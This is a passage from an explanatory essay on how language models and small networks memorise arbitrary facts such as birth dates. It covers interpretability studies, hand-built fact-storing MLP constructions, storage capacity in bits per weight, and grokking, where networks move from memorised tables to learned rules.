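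The two models had memorised the same facts, but a table of what one stored would be indexed by name, while a table for the other would be indexed by long runs of text that begin with a name. It can therefore be wrong to describe a network as storing a table from people to dates, even when it can reproduce every date.

The way the model stored facts also carried over from one group of people to another. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and drew the training questions only from this group. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. The new dates gave no information about the old ones, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to attach facts to names. The task therefore has shared structure that a list of names and dates doesn't include, even though its answers follow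 no rule.

A different kind of model, trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, recalled birth dates well but birth cities poorly. A missing "Bellevue" is fairly easy to guess from the "WA" after it, so the model could often fill in the city without connecting it to the person. The parts of a date are arbitrary, and the day can't be guessed from the month or the year, so the model had to link each part to the name.

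These were small models trained on artificial text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and justifies this choice by citing evidence that models trained on them store and use facts much as large language models do.

### Dates that a model can give but not use

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that some models that gave a full birth date correctly did badly when asked only for the year. The biographies used the American order, as in "October 2, 1996", so the models had learned to produce the year after the month and the day.

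Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model which could recall birth dates almost perfectly still needed tens of thousands of examples to learn to say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. After training on 10,000 people, it was right 75.9 per cent of the time on new people, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It was right 94.2 per cent of the time when it wrote down the month first. With 50,000 people in the training set, it reached 95.3 per cent without writing down the month.

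The models could almost never identify a person from their birth date. If the biographies always gave the name first, the models couldn't name the person even when the question supplied all six attributes.

Anyone with a printed table of names and dates could read just the year, check whether the month was even, or search the dates to find a name. Someone who took the table as a full explanation of the network would therefore expect abilities that it lacks. This supports the view that a table leaves out something worth knowing, even when the facts are arbitrary. The missing information is fairly modest, though, because it concerns the order and direction in which the network can retrieve a date, not how its neurons store one.

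Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar weaknesses in GPT-4, a model from 2023. It could give celebrities' birth dates 99 per cent of the time, but when it had to say directly which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time. A model can avoid the problem by writing out the two dates before answering.

### Is the year different from the day and month?

In real life, a year of birth is much less arbitrary than a birthday. It limits when someone could have gone to school, fought in a war or died. A model trained on ordinary text might therefore organise people by their year of birth.

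Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found evidence that a language model's representation of a person's name encodes the person's birth year. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded the vector of 5,120 numbers at the end of each name, about a third of the way through the layers. Seven weighted sums of these numbers accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the years that the model gave. When they shuffled the years among the people, they found no such relationship.

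They then shifted the vectors along these directions and asked the question again. Along one direction, larger and larger shifts changed the model's answer for Popper's year of birth from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Shifts the other way gave 1882 and then 1880. Across 100 people whom they had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the year in the answer was 0.84. The directions therefore affect the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

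These weighted sums specify the year only roughly. If the birth years were spread evenly over a century, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation would leave a typical error of nearly nine years. Knowing the year that precisely provides about 1.5 of the 15.16 bits in a full date. The model answers with an exact year, so the remaining information must either be elsewhere in the vector, in a form that the weighted sums miss, or enter in later layers.

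The directions also aren't specific to birth years. Shifts along them changed the year of death too, with a correlation of 0.68. Some connection between the two is reasonable because few people live past 100, but shifts aimed at one quantity often changed others, including unrelated ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that part of what they found may be a general scale from small numbers to large ones.

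Google DeepMind's argument is compatible with a year direction, since an approximate year could be an early version of the answer. However, an approximate year also helps with many other questions, such as who Popper's contemporaries were. If the model uses the same direction for those questions, the direction is a macrofeature that is useful well beyond the birth-date task.

The day and month of a person's birth have much less to do with the rest of their life than the year does, so one would expect a model to store them more or less as they are. The studies described here do not test this. Heinzerling and Inui looked only at the year. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave their probe only a name, they tested only the month, because there were too many full dates to classify. The probe succeeded, but this shows only that the month could be read from the model. The birth years in their data were also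 random, so they were no more related to the rest of a person's life than the birthdays were. A direct test would apply Heinzerling and Inui's method to the position of each birthday within the year, using the same people and the same model.

### Birthdays the training text never gave

If nothing else about a person helps to predict their birthday, researchers can estimate a model's error rate on birthdays without looking at its weights.

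*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as its example of arbitrary facts. It leaves out the year, so each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. The argument relies on the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This measure builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised.

If a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then a statement removed at random has a 20 per cent chance of being one the other 999 don't repeat. By the same reasoning, a new statement drawn from the same source would have about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. The model could only guess that birthday, and would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

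*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves this for calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. If no single fact is too likely, such a model makes up facts of this kind at a rate close to the singleton rate, even when its training text contains no errors. The 2025 paper gives a lower bound on errors that also depends on the singleton rate, excluding cases where the answer is "I don't know". Further training can reduce the errors, for instance by teaching a model to decline to answer.

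In the theorem, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are absent from it. The theorem does not imply that models forget the facts that appear once. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give a separate reason to expect models to have difficulty recalling them, because a model trained on each fact in only one form often couldn't retrieve it.

None of this applies to the weekday example. The 2023 paper finds no statistical reason for models to make up systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic.

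### Memorising by geometry

The error rate depends on the facts, not on how a network stores them, so it can't show whether the stored facts are arranged in a useful way. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) claims that networks often arrange facts in a way that a lookup table doesn't capture.

Associative memory and geometric memory are two ways to memorise which points in a graph are neighbours. In associative memory, each point u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W stores the pairs. The score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) is high only if u and v are neighbours. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the information. In the simplest case the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and points connected by several steps also have similar vectors, even if they never appear together in the training data.

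To tell the two apart, they used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length spread out from one central point. They trained transformers on every pair of neighbours. They also trained them, on 75 per cent of the paths, to name the first point on the route from the centre when given the point at the far end. With an associative memory, answering for one of the remaining paths would mean tracing it back one neighbour at a time, for up to ten steps, without writing any of them down. Previous work suggested that this would be extremely hard to learn. The transformers nevertheless learned the task on graphs of up to 50,000 points, in some cases with 100 per cent accuracy on the remaining paths.

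The vectors for points on the same path clustered together, which suggests that the model only had to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most similar to the end point's. The same clusters appeared in a model trained only on pairs of neighbours, with no questions about routes.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not find a simple reason for this. The networks had enough room for an associative memory, and some small networks memorised the pairs associatively when the researchers kept their vectors fixed during training. On very small graphs, associative memory appeared after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also doesn't always give a shorter description than a list of pairs. The researchers trace the geometry to a known tendency in a simpler kind of network, but leave open why it appears in transformers.

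The result complicates the argument that pure memorisation leaves no meaningful intermediate states. The choice of which points are neighbours in these graphs is arbitrary, and knowing some pairs barely helps to predict others. Yet the networks learned to represent which path a point is on, a feature that applies to many points and helps to answer a different question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that models can reason with such features is limited to abstract tasks like this one.

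In a list that contained only people and their birthdays, each person would be linked to one date, and people would be connected to each other only by sharing a birthday. Placing those people close together would just restate the table. Facts about real people have many more connections, through cities, employers, wars and contemporaries, and many of these are related to a person's year of birth. If language models memorise these facts geometrically, that could explain why Heinzerling and Inui found directions for the year, and it would give little reason to expect similar ones for the day or the month.

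## Whether the storage of facts can be rebuilt by hand

Google DeepMind argued that a memorised table has no explanation beyond its contents. One way to test this is to build such a table into a network by hand. If someone could write down weights, without any training, that store a list of random facts as efficiently as a trained network does, we would know something about the storage besides the list itself, namely how to turn the list into weights.

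In 2026, two interpretability researchers set this as a public challenge.

### Random pairs and random labels

The network in the challenge receives two tokens and must output a label. A short program lists every possible pair of tokens, shuffles the list, keeps as many pairs as the experimenter wants, and divides the labels evenly among them. No rule connects the pairs to the labels, so the network can only solve the task by memorising them.

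To find out which parts of a network matter for this task, the researchers trained many versions of a one-layer transformer and measured how many facts each could learn perfectly. Adding an MLP layer raised the number by 60 to 373 per cent, more than any other change did. Attention hardly mattered, since adding up one vector for each token worked as well or better.

The challenge therefore uses a network with little more than an MLP layer. Each neuron adds a weight for the first token to a weight for the second and replaces a negative total with zero. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. There are fewer neurons than tokens in the vocabulary, so each token can't have its own neuron.

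Entrants may use formulas, greedy procedures or combinatorial designs. They may not use gradient descent (the usual training method) or any other general-purpose optimiser, because these can find weights that work without anyone understanding why.

### Marking a label with silent neurons

The researchers' own entry assigns a set of neurons to each label. A neuron usually belongs to several labels, but no two labels have exactly the same set. When a label is correct, all its neurons should output exactly zero. Other neurons should be active as often as possible, and an active neuron lowers the score of every label it belongs to. The correct label then keeps a score of zero while the wrong ones fall below it.

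The construction marks the correct label with silent neurons because they all output the same number. If active neurons marked it instead, some neurons belonging to a wrong label would often be active too, and the network could choose the wrong label if those neurons were more strongly active.

In this invented example, four neurons store the birth months of six people. Each month has its own pair of neurons, and there are exactly six ways to choose two neurons from four. The weights are:

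| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Diaz | Egan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the weights for each first name and surname, and replacing negative totals with zero, gives each neuron's output:

| Person | Month | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
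| Ana Diaz | May | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben Diaz | January | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo Diaz | April | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana Egan | February | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben Egan | June | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo Egan | March | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

May belongs to neurons 3 and 4, which are both inactive for Ana Diaz, so May scores 0. January and April each score −1, February and June −2, and March −3. May has the highest score, so the network outputs May, which is correct.

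A simple procedure sets the weights. Neuron 2 belongs to January, April and March, so it has to be silent for Ben Diaz, Cleo Diaz and Cleo Egan. "Cleo" is the most common first name among these three, so it gets a weight of −1, which keeps the neuron silent for Cleo Diaz and Cleo Egan. Ben Diaz contains no token with a weight of −1, so "Ben" and "Diaz" both get 0. The remaining tokens, "Ana" and "Egan", get 1.

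The months in this example suit the neurons perfectly, but random facts would not. In the real task, each label has many pairs, and silencing a neuron for all of a label's pairs also silences it for other pairs where it should be active. If all the neurons of a wrong label are silent, that label ties with the correct one.

### How the hand-coded weights compared

When the researchers required only 90 per cent of the answers to be correct, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded networks of the same size. This ratio stayed nearly constant as the networks grew. In both kinds of network, the number of stored facts increased roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

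The hand-coded networks did much worse when every answer had to be correct. At one size they stored about 1/27 as many facts as trained networks, and the gap widened in larger networks. The researchers suspect a flaw in their procedure. One likely difficulty is that a single accidental tie fails the test, and a larger table has more chances for a tie.

They also kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights. These hybrid networks stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained ones at both levels of accuracy. The hybrids still did much better than networks with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-coded input weights helped.

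The trained networks did not look much like the hand-coded ones. They seemed to mark labels with active neurons instead of the silent ones used in the hand-coded networks. When a trained network held only as many facts as a hand-coded one could, its input weights clustered around three values, a little like the hand-coded −1, 0 and 1. But when it held as many facts as it could, they were much more spread out.

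### Storing facts as a sum of outer products

The outer-product memories of the 1970s are an older way to store facts by hand. The matrix M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … stores each fact as a key k paired with a value v. To recall a fact, the network multiplies M by the fact's key and picks the value most similar to the result. Such a matrix is often called a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

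Suppose a matrix stores the birth months of Karl Popper (July) and Bertrand Russell (May). Let Popper's key be (1, 0) and Russell's (0.6, 0.8), so that the keys overlap by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Let July be (1, 0) and May be (0, 1). The two outer products add up to

| | First entry of key | Second entry of key |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1 | 0 |
| May | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Multiplying this matrix by Popper's key gives 1 for July and 0.6 for May, so the correct month gets the higher score. The 0.6 is interference from Russell and equals the overlap between their keys. The margin, or the correct score minus the highest wrong one, is 0.4. If the keys overlapped by only 0.1, the margin would be 0.9.

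The interference disappears if someone works out the matrix for both facts together:

| | First entry of key | Second entry of key |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1 | −0.75 |
| May | 0 | 1.25 |

Popper's key now gives exactly 1 for July and 0 for May, and Russell's key gives 0 and 1. But the entries no longer each belong to a single fact. The −0.75 stops Russell's key from also producing July, so it depends on both keys, and adding a third fact could change every entry. This may be part of why researchers find it so hard to read stored facts from trained weights. A short procedure still produces the matrix, even though its entries look arbitrary.

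With longer vectors, random keys overlap much less, and the interference from different facts partly cancels out. For 10,000 facts with random keys and values of 1,000 numbers each, the interference is typically about 14 per cent of the signal when the right answer is compared with a given wrong one. For a million facts it would be about 140 per cent, and recall would fail. The number of facts that fit therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries in the matrix, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

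In *Understanding factual recall in transformers via associative memories* (2024), Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti proved that one-layer transformers can store a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of weights. They also gave an explicit recipe for an MLP layer that stores facts. However, their proof guarantees fewer facts per weight than the theoretical limit, and the shortfall is a factor that grows with the eleventh power of the logarithm of the number of facts. With natural logarithms and no constants, this factor would be about 40 billion for 10,000 facts. The recipe does far better in experiments than the guarantee implies, but still falls well short of trained networks.

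### An encoder and a decoder

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, narrowed this gap by solving for all the facts together. They used gated MLP layers, which are common in current language models. Each neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. The sum that passes through the nonlinearity acts as a gate, because the neuron outputs zero when that sum is zero.

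In the simplest case, each key represents a pair of positions, with 1 in one position, −1 in the other and 0 everywhere else. There is one neuron for each position. If the key has 1 in position 3 and −1 in position 7, only the gate of neuron 3 is open, and that neuron outputs the entry in row 3, column 7 of a matrix with its sign reversed. To store the number 12 for this pair, that entry is set to −12. The matrix is a lookup table, and anyone who knows how it was built can read the stored numbers from it.

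For the less tidy keys of a real network, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random and find the other weights by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each fact. A solution exists for almost any set of keys, as long as the number of neurons times the length of a key is at least the number of facts.

This produces one number per fact, but the rest of the network needs a whole answer vector. Dugan and colleagues use a random matrix to compress each answer vector into a much shorter list of numbers. One part of the layer, the encoder, outputs this short list, and a final matrix, the decoder, expands it into a full vector. The expanded vector only has to score higher for the right answer than for any wrong one, even if it doesn't match the original exactly, so the length of the short list can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

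The number of weights is then roughly proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of answers, provided the answers are well spread out. The theoretical limit has the same form, because naming one of N answers takes log2 N bits.

In experiments, Dugan and colleagues' recipe needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, but networks trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer still. When the researchers kept the division into encoder and decoder but trained both parts, this gap fell to about four times. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the recipe sets the weights in the two parts. Training them makes the storage more efficient, but nobody chose the resulting weights for a known reason.

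Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of how easily a network can tell the answer vectors apart. It accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in how large a network needed to be, and it worked for both constructed and trained networks. This suggests that the two kinds face the same difficulty, though they might deal with it in different ways.

The researchers who set the hand-coding challenge came across this recipe just before publishing. In early tests, a version adapted to their task beat both their hand-coded and hybrid networks, though it stored far fewer facts than trained networks. They didn't adopt it because they thought gradient descent was very unlikely to learn anything like it.

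### Every MLP layer as a memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, returned to sums of outer products. Each neuron in their layer multiplies two randomly weighted sums, and the pattern of activity over all the neurons is used as the key. The output matrix is the sum of the outer products of these keys with the answers.

Multiplying the sums has the effect of squaring the overlap between keys, at least approximately. Popper's and Russell's keys overlap by 0.6, so the interference between them would fall to about 0.36 and the margin would rise from 0.4 to about 0.64. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin is at least

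1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of the input and output vectors, and C a constant. The layer has on the order of md weights. To keep the same margin with twice as many facts, it needs slightly more than twice as many weights.

An MLP layer inside a transformer needs a clear margin because attention passes it a noisy version of the key. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences of meaningless tokens that had one key hidden among them. An MLP layer stores every fact once all its margins are above zero, but the whole transformer answered reliably only when they were well above zero. Packing in as many facts as possible can therefore produce a memory that the rest of the network can't use.

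Their most efficient version fits its weights to the particular keys and answers by least squares. It needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained layer to store the same facts, and at most 3 times as many when both were inside a transformer. Of the published methods described here, this one comes closest to matching trained networks.

The title refers to a further result, which applies to every MLP layer of this general kind, trained or not. Given a set of inputs and the layer's outputs for them, the layer is exactly equal to a sum of outer products with a correction for the overlaps, provided the inputs produce varied enough patterns of activity. This is the same kind of correction that removed the interference between Popper and Russell.

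This result doesn't settle how trained networks store facts, because it would also hold for an MLP layer in a network that had learned the calendar rule. Someone could rewrite that layer as a memory of a few thousand dates, and it would still give correct weekdays for dates that were not among them. So being able to write a layer as a memory doesn't show that the layer has memorised anything.

Garcia and colleagues say that their analysis applies to constructed layers in one-layer transformers, and leave pretrained language models for later work. They do show one practical use for a separate memory, which is editing facts. In a small transformer trained to use a fixed MLP layer for facts about books and their authors, they replaced the whole layer with one that stored a revised list, in which 10 per cent of the facts had changed. The edited model scored 0.999 on a standard measure of editing,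 where 1 is perfect, while the best existing method scored 0.550. The facts were easy to replace because the researchers had kept them in one place from the start, which isn't guaranteed in a language model trained in the usual way.

### How many bits a weight can hold

The hand-coding experiments compare one network with another. Other researchers have measured how much information networks store per weight, and these measurements can be used to estimate how large a network must be to hold a given table.

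*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) trained small networks to reproduce a table of random zeros and ones, with one token giving the row and another the column. The networks learned the whole table when they had about one weight for every two entries. Each entry is one bit, so they stored about 2 bits per weight. The best hand-built construction in the report stored 1.58 bits per weight.

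In that construction, each neuron contributes a simple pattern to the table and the network adds the patterns together. For example, two neurons can produce this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One neuron outputs 1 at the four corners, where rows 1 and 3 meet columns 1 and 3. The other outputs 1 in column 2 for rows 1 and 2. Neither pattern is meaningful by itself, but together they add up to the table. The trained networks were messier because they could use fractions and subtract patterns as well as add them. The author thought these networks worked in essentially the same way but could not explain the extra capacity.

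Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar figure for language models in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of many sizes on the same kind of invented biographies. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained and, from how well a model predicted the details, how many of those bits it must have learned. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Reducing the precision of each weight to 8 bits did not lower the capacity.

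John Morris and colleagues reached a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which allow no generalisation, and measured how many bits each model saved in encoding the sequences it had seen. As they added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

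Morris and colleagues count every bit of a random sequence, and the model only has to continue a sequence it has already seen. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information about people, which the model has to learn from ordinary sentences, in some cases worded in several ways. The two studies also differ in the amount of training. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, but neither study isolates the cause.

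The earlier example of 10,000 random birth dates requires 151,600 bits. The table below gives the number of weights needed to hold them at different rates, ignoring any weights needed to recognise the names:

| Rate | Bits per weight | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight in use | 16 | 9,475 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | about 42,100 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 75,800 |
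| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 151,600 |

Even 75,800 weights would be less than 0.003 per cent of the weights in Pythia 2.8B, the model used in the athlete experiments. If Garcia and colleagues' factor of 6 to 10 also applied to this task, their best recipe would need about 450,000 to 760,000 weights.

These rates also affect ARC's test for when to stop searching, which limits the optimisation to the number of bits in the weights. If a network stores between 2 and 3.6 bits in each 16-bit weight, this limit is roughly 4 to 8 times what the network can hold. The limit will therefore often fail to rule out a table that the network could not have stored.

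Capacity measurements show how many facts a network learns through gradient descent, which may be fewer than it could hold. A reader of the hand-coding challenge tested one unusual design that had learned at most 504 facts in training. When the reader copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned 672, the design gave all 672 correctly.

### What a matching construction would show

A hand-written recipe that stored as much as a trained network would prove that someone knows an efficient way to store a table. That would count against the strongest form of Google DeepMind's argument. The recipe could be useful even if no neuron had a meaning, just as we can understand the matrix for Popper and Russell once we know how to calculate it.

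If a hand-built network stored facts as efficiently as a trained one, that would be only weak evidence that the two use the same method, because the same theoretical limit applies to every method. The Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers by different calculations, and there may be even more ways to store a random table.

The hand-coding researchers found a way to store every possible pair perfectly, as long as the network has one more neuron than there are tokens. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token sets the activity of the first token's neuron to a level that stands for the label. The researchers think this method is close to the theoretical limit but doubt that trained networks do anything similar, since only two neurons are active for each fact.

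In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) constructed a memory that stores combinations of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a person, "was born on" and a date. Unlike language models, it can return any one of the three when given the other two. It assigns three neurons to every possible pairing of a subject and an answer. For the correct pairing, the subject and the relation both match, and the neuron squares their sum to give 4. No wrong answer gets a total above 2.

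This memory could name a person from their date of birth, which the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments could almost never do. It is also wasteful, because it would need 300 million neurons for 10,000 people with 10,000 different birth dates.

Efficiency may soon stop being the difficult part. Shortly after publishing the challenge, one of the researchers reported that AI agents had found hand-coded weights that seemed to match trained networks and sometimes did slightly better. He had not yet checked these results carefully. He had since asked the agents to find recipes whose weights and activity patterns also resembled those of trained networks.

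Even a close resemblance between hand-built and trained weights would leave room for doubt, because weights that look alike can respond differently to damage. A stronger test would be to use the recipe to predict which facts a trained network will lose when researchers remove particular neurons, or how its weights will change when it learns one more fact. If those predictions were correct and a list of the facts could not have produced them, researchers would have good reason to think the network uses the same method.

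## How to tell a stored table from a learned rule

The networks in the hand-coding challenge hold a table because they had nothing else to learn. With most other networks, researchers have to find out whether the answers come from a table, a rule or a mixture of the two, and they often can't tell from the answers alone. For example, a network that gives the right weekday for every date in its training data may have memorised those dates or learned the calendar rule.

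Some of the clearest evidence comes from small networks that did both, one after the other.

### A network that memorised first and learned the rule later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, for training and kept the rest for testing.

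The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on pairs it had not seen. A table of 3,830 rows would then have been a fair description of what it had learned. But the researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The finished network used the Clock mechanism, which places numbers on circles and adds their angles. It used five circles, each with a different frequency, and added up their scores for each candidate answer. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so with equal weights its total is 5, while an answer off by one totals about −2.

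Because the rule uses only five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could separate it from everything else in the network. They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in the two input numbers, then measured the error in two ways:

- Restricted loss is the error when only the waves that belong to the rule remain. It shows how well the rule would do by itself.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those waves are missing. It shows how well the network would do by memorisation, because a memorised table should be spread over all the frequencies and lose little when a few of them go.

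The two measures show what happened while the network's answers were hardly changing:

| Passes through the data | Error on training pairs | Error on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Between 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, the network kept giving the right answers for the training pairs but relied less and less on memorisation. Someone who saw only its answers would have thought it was still using a table. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came later, when training removed the memorised part.

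By the end of training, the network depended almost entirely on the rule. When the researchers deleted every wave outside the five frequencies, the error fell by 70 per cent. When they deleted the directions in the MLP layer's activity that carry the rule, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says researchers have demonstrated measures like these most completely in grokking. A serious limitation is that the researchers could define the measures only after working out the rule in the finished network. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the rule, or whether there is one, so nobody can delete it and see what is left.

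### Why training can replace a table with a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network that already gets every training pair right may still change from a stored table to a learned rule because the rule can give the same answers with smaller weights.

The explanation relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Training can still reduce the error on examples the network already gets right by making it more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay discourages. A circuit is efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with small weights. A stored table is quick to learn but needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. The rule takes longer to learn, but the size of the weights it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples.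 Once part of the rule is in place, training can reduce the combined error and penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the table.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise. They trained others on so many pairs that almost all of the output came from the rule. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the networks with the rule did not.

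If this is right, memorising should be more efficient than using the rule when the number of examples is below some critical value. The researchers predicted that a network could therefore lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on all the pairs until they had the rule, then continued training on only some of the pairs. When that subset was small enough, accuracy on the pairs left out fell to nearly zero, even though every pair still in training followed the rule. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the researchers had also predicted.

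Near the critical dataset size, a network might keep both the table and the rule. In 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one that got 83 per cent right.

The calendar has a similar trade-off, measured in bits rather than the size of weights. The program for the rule takes about 2,400 bits and each weekday in a table takes 2.81 bits, so the table is shorter than the program if it lists fewer than about 855 weekdays. Random birth dates have no such crossover, because they follow no rule that could replace the table.

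In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), weight decay helped networks learn a rule only within a certain range of strengths. The networks were trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. They never learned the rule at the two weakest settings, but learned it in all ten runs at each of four middle settings. They learned it in three runs at a stronger setting and in none at the strongest.

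Weight decay may not be necessary for grokking, however. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that did, while their weights grew. This rules out the idea that the weights must shrink. It is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which compares how much weight a table and a rule need for the same score. Without weight decay, a network can keep increasing its scores, so its weights may grow even if the rule needs less weight than the table for the same score.

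Researchers also disagree about what drives the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes it to the effective learning rate, roughly the size of each update relative to the weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares networks with matched weight sizes and concludes that a change in their internal representations is the better sign that generalisation is coming. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the size of the weights controls how long the delay lasts, but the weights do not have to reach a particular size.

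Varma and colleagues accept their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that other effects of training also favour the rule. The evidence that a network can move from a table to a rule is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it does.

### When a network needs both

A network that has learned the rule for modular addition no longer needs a stored table of sums, but forming English plurals requires both a rule and a list of exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when a network can both learn a rule and store exceptions to it.

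In one model, each input is a list of random numbers and each label is +1 or −1. For most examples, the label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. For the remaining fraction, ε, a coin toss decides the label. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The network has to reproduce the random labels from training and also apply the rule to new inputs.

A network that computes only a single weighted sum can't both follow the rule and memorise the coin tosses well. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half the coin tosses wrong, and changing the weights to fit the tosses makes it worse at the rule.

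Farné and colleagues then analysed very wide networks with one layer of neurons, in which training sets only the output weights and the input weights stay random. They found that the result depends on the balance between two properties of the neurons' nonlinearity. One, μ₁, measures the part of the response that is proportional to the neuron's input, which helps with the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures the rest of the response, which lets the network store a label for one input without much effect on others. If training minimises the squared error, the best balance is

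μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The best ratio is about 1.03 when 10 per cent of the labels are set by coin toss and about 0.83 when 20 per cent are, so a larger share of exceptions needs relatively more of the second property. At the best ratio, the network stores every coin-toss label and still applies the rule as well as any network of this kind can. At a higher ratio, it needs a penalty on large weights to apply the rule equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some of the coin-toss labels. At a lower ratio, it can store them all but learns the rule less well.

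Even at its best, such a network may still make many errors on new inputs. With 10 per cent of the training labels set by coin toss and about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, the lowest error on new inputs was 20.8 per cent, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1 per cent for any method. The gap matters more when data is plentiful, because these networks need about four times as many examples to halve the error, while the best possible method needs only twice as many.

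The researchers also tried networks with trained internal layers. They labelled photographs of cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 photographs of cars random labels. After training, they froze the internal layers and refitted the output weights with penalties of different strengths. In a four-layer network, the output weights that were most accurate on new photographs of cats and dogs also reproduced every car's random label. In a two-layer network with random internal layers, the output weights that were most accurate on cats and dogs got many of the cars' labels wrong.

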